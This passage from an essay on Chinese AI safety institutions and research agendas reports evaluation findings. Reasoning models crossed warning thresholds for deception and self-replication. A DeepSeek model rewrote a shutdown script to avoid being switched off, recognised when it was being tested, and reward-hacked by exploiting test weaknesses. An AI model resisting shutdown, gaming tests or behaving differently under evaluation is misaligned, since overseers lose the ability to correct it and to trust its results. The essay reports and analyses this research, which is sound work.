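Shanghai AI Laboratory had addressed these dangers in 2025 with its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI. The framework sets "red lines", levels of risk that nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. That July, the laboratory used it to test recent models for strategic deception, self-replication and collusion, as well as help with cyberattacks and weapons. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed yellow lines for deception and self-replication. The laboratory mostly builds tests for developers, but it has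 at least considered when they should stop, since crossing a red line would be grounds for suspending a model's development or release. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies based on similar thresholds in 2023.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), commissioned by DeepSeek and published in November, is a more detailed case. The two organizations agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could neither revise nor veto the findings. These terms were stronger than those METR had with Anthropic. However, Concordia AI could only send requests to the model and study its answers.

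The assessment covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the strongest models in every area, and it showed little capacity to copy or improve itself. But it rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails, and in 12% with them. The difference matters because anyone who downloads the model can run it without guardrails.

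Concordia AI also checked the records for signs that the model had noticed it was being tested. It found many in the shutdown tests, so the 40% may not reflect what the model would do in real use. The model also showed some tendency towards reward hacking, by searching for answers directly or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. Anthropic's investigators found both problems in Claude.

The categories in the assessment look European. "Systemic risk" is the term in the EU's code of practice, and the five areas are the code's four risks with biology and chemistry separated. In 2026 the European AI Office selected Concordia AI and 19 other organizations for a workshop on who should be allowed to evaluate such models. Two of the benchmarks that the model often recognized, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, share their names with experiments by Anthropic and Palisade Research,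 an American non-profit. The assessment, by a Beijing organization, found some of these largely Western-defined dangers in a Hangzhou company's model.

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

Foreign examples also influenced how Chinese researchers organized themselves. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association began with a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about advanced AI in the late 2010s. In 2023, prominent Chinese figures attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and some signed an American non-profit's statement on the risk of extinction. This made the subject more respectable in China. Britain and the United States then founded their safety institutes, and the Chinese group began building an equivalent.

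The association's best-known leaders are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. They launched it in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. It connects existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its Chinese name includes the term "research network" and has "development" before "safety".

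One surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has had little to do with AI safety. It is a body under the industry ministry that coordinates trade associations, such as the one for semiconductors. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industry.

The association doesn't test models, although several of its members do. It mainly represents China in talks with other countries' institutes, and Singer and colleagues think the government supports it largely because it wants to take part in them. A country can set up a counterpart institution for diplomatic reasons without changing what its laboratories study. But the association gives scientists who worry about catastrophic risks more standing with officials, which could eventually affect research.

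### Two editions of the Singapore Consensus

Yao and Xue also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, the nearest thing to a joint research agenda. A planning committee of eight drafted the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), using proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and 13 other sources, many of them from Western companies and institutes, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. The committee also used a survey of alignment led from Peking University and a paper on trustworthy AI that Zhou Bowen co-wrote. Conference participants then commented on the draft, and the organizers revised it over several rounds.

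This procedure is good at finding topics that nobody objects to, but it doesn't rank them. The 2026 writers report a high level of agreement on priorities but admit that contributors disagree about how to prioritize the research. The organizers also looked for "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing, such as incident reports and filters that keep weapons instructions out of training data. A list assembled this way will make national agendas look more alike than they are. Whoever writes the first draft also strongly influences what participants discuss.

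| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries at the meeting | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members from Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same, plus societal resilience |
| AI agents | Part of the general agenda | Also a companion report with ten principles |
| Robots | Scope note and passing examples | The same, plus misuse of drones |
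| Brain-inspired AI | Absent | Absent from the main report |

Most of the changes between the 2025 and 2026 versions respond to events. The 2026 version gave societal resilience its own section because incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It also gave more space to agents, downloadable models and models that recognize when they are being tested. It dropped the 2025 passage on agent foundations, a mathematical theory that donors had already begun to abandon.

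Chinese participation grew as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI as one of three lead writers. It also lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, none of which appeared in the 2025 edition. Yet this brought little attention to the routes to AGI that CSET associates with China. Both editions cover general-purpose AI, including models that produce "robotic actions", but they mention robots mostly as examples, such as a lawn mower that is easy to control because it can do only one thing. Neither edition includes injuries in homes or factories as a research area. Both define AGI by cognitive work and add that it could do most valuable remote work.

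Zeng Yi took part in the 2025 edition, which cites his group's work on co-alignment when discussing how society might adapt if people came to recognize AI systems as autonomous entities. He is not listed as a contributor to the 2026 edition, and its much longer section on resilience no longer discusses such recognition. A new passage on the "cognitive science" of AI covers the psychology of language models, not machines built like brains.

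### Similar systems or a borrowed framing

Research agendas may converge because the systems are alike. OpenClaw had the same flaws wherever it ran, and a DeepSeek model interfered with its own shutdown much as Western models had in earlier tests. Companies in both countries reward language models for completing tasks, so the models are likely to learn similar bad habits, and careful testers will find them regardless of which earlier research they have read. The similar household robot tests from Shanghai and Germany also suggest this, since no joint agenda had called for them.

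Still, someone has to think of a test before anyone can run it. Researchers can only learn that a model will rewrite a shutdown script by giving it one and telling it to stop. The risk thresholds, the shutdown experiments and the idea of a national safety institute all appeared in the United States or Europe before Chinese organizations adopted them. Chinese scientists mostly went looking for these ideas and had their own reasons for wanting them, so "exported" is a slightly misleading word for how the ideas spread.

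Ideas also travel in the other direction. The 2026 Singapore paper, to which Pan Xudong of Fudan contributed, cites research on evaluation faking, the problem studied at Fudan, alongside a British group's tests of Claude. Chinese findings seem to spread more easily when they answer a question that Western researchers already ask. Zeng's proposal to change the question, by letting human values adapt too, was cited once in a discussion of institutions and not mentioned again. These are only two examples, but they fit the idea that researchers borrow a framing better than the idea that they simply work with similar systems.

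The 2026 committee's agenda barely covers robots, although China makes most of the world's humanoids and more than a third of the committee came from Chinese institutions. This suggests that the agenda doesn't simply reflect the machines each country builds. If it did, someone would probably have pressed for a section on physical harm. The organizers had limited the scope to general-purpose AI, and none of the Chinese companies they invited is mainly a robot maker.

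The apparent agreement also depends on a few closely connected people and organizations. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's AI safety group and sits on the Singapore committee. Concordia AI co-wrote the laboratory's framework, assessed DeepSeek's model, supplied a lead writer in Singapore and has joined Zhou's group at TC260. The framework, the assessment and the joint agenda are therefore not three independent signs that Chinese researchers share Western concerns.

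The study of malicious tasks is stronger evidence, because neither of the institutions behind it, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, appears on either Singapore list. The researchers may have come across self-preserving agents in their own work or in American papers. The dates of their first experiments and the papers they cited at the time would help show which.
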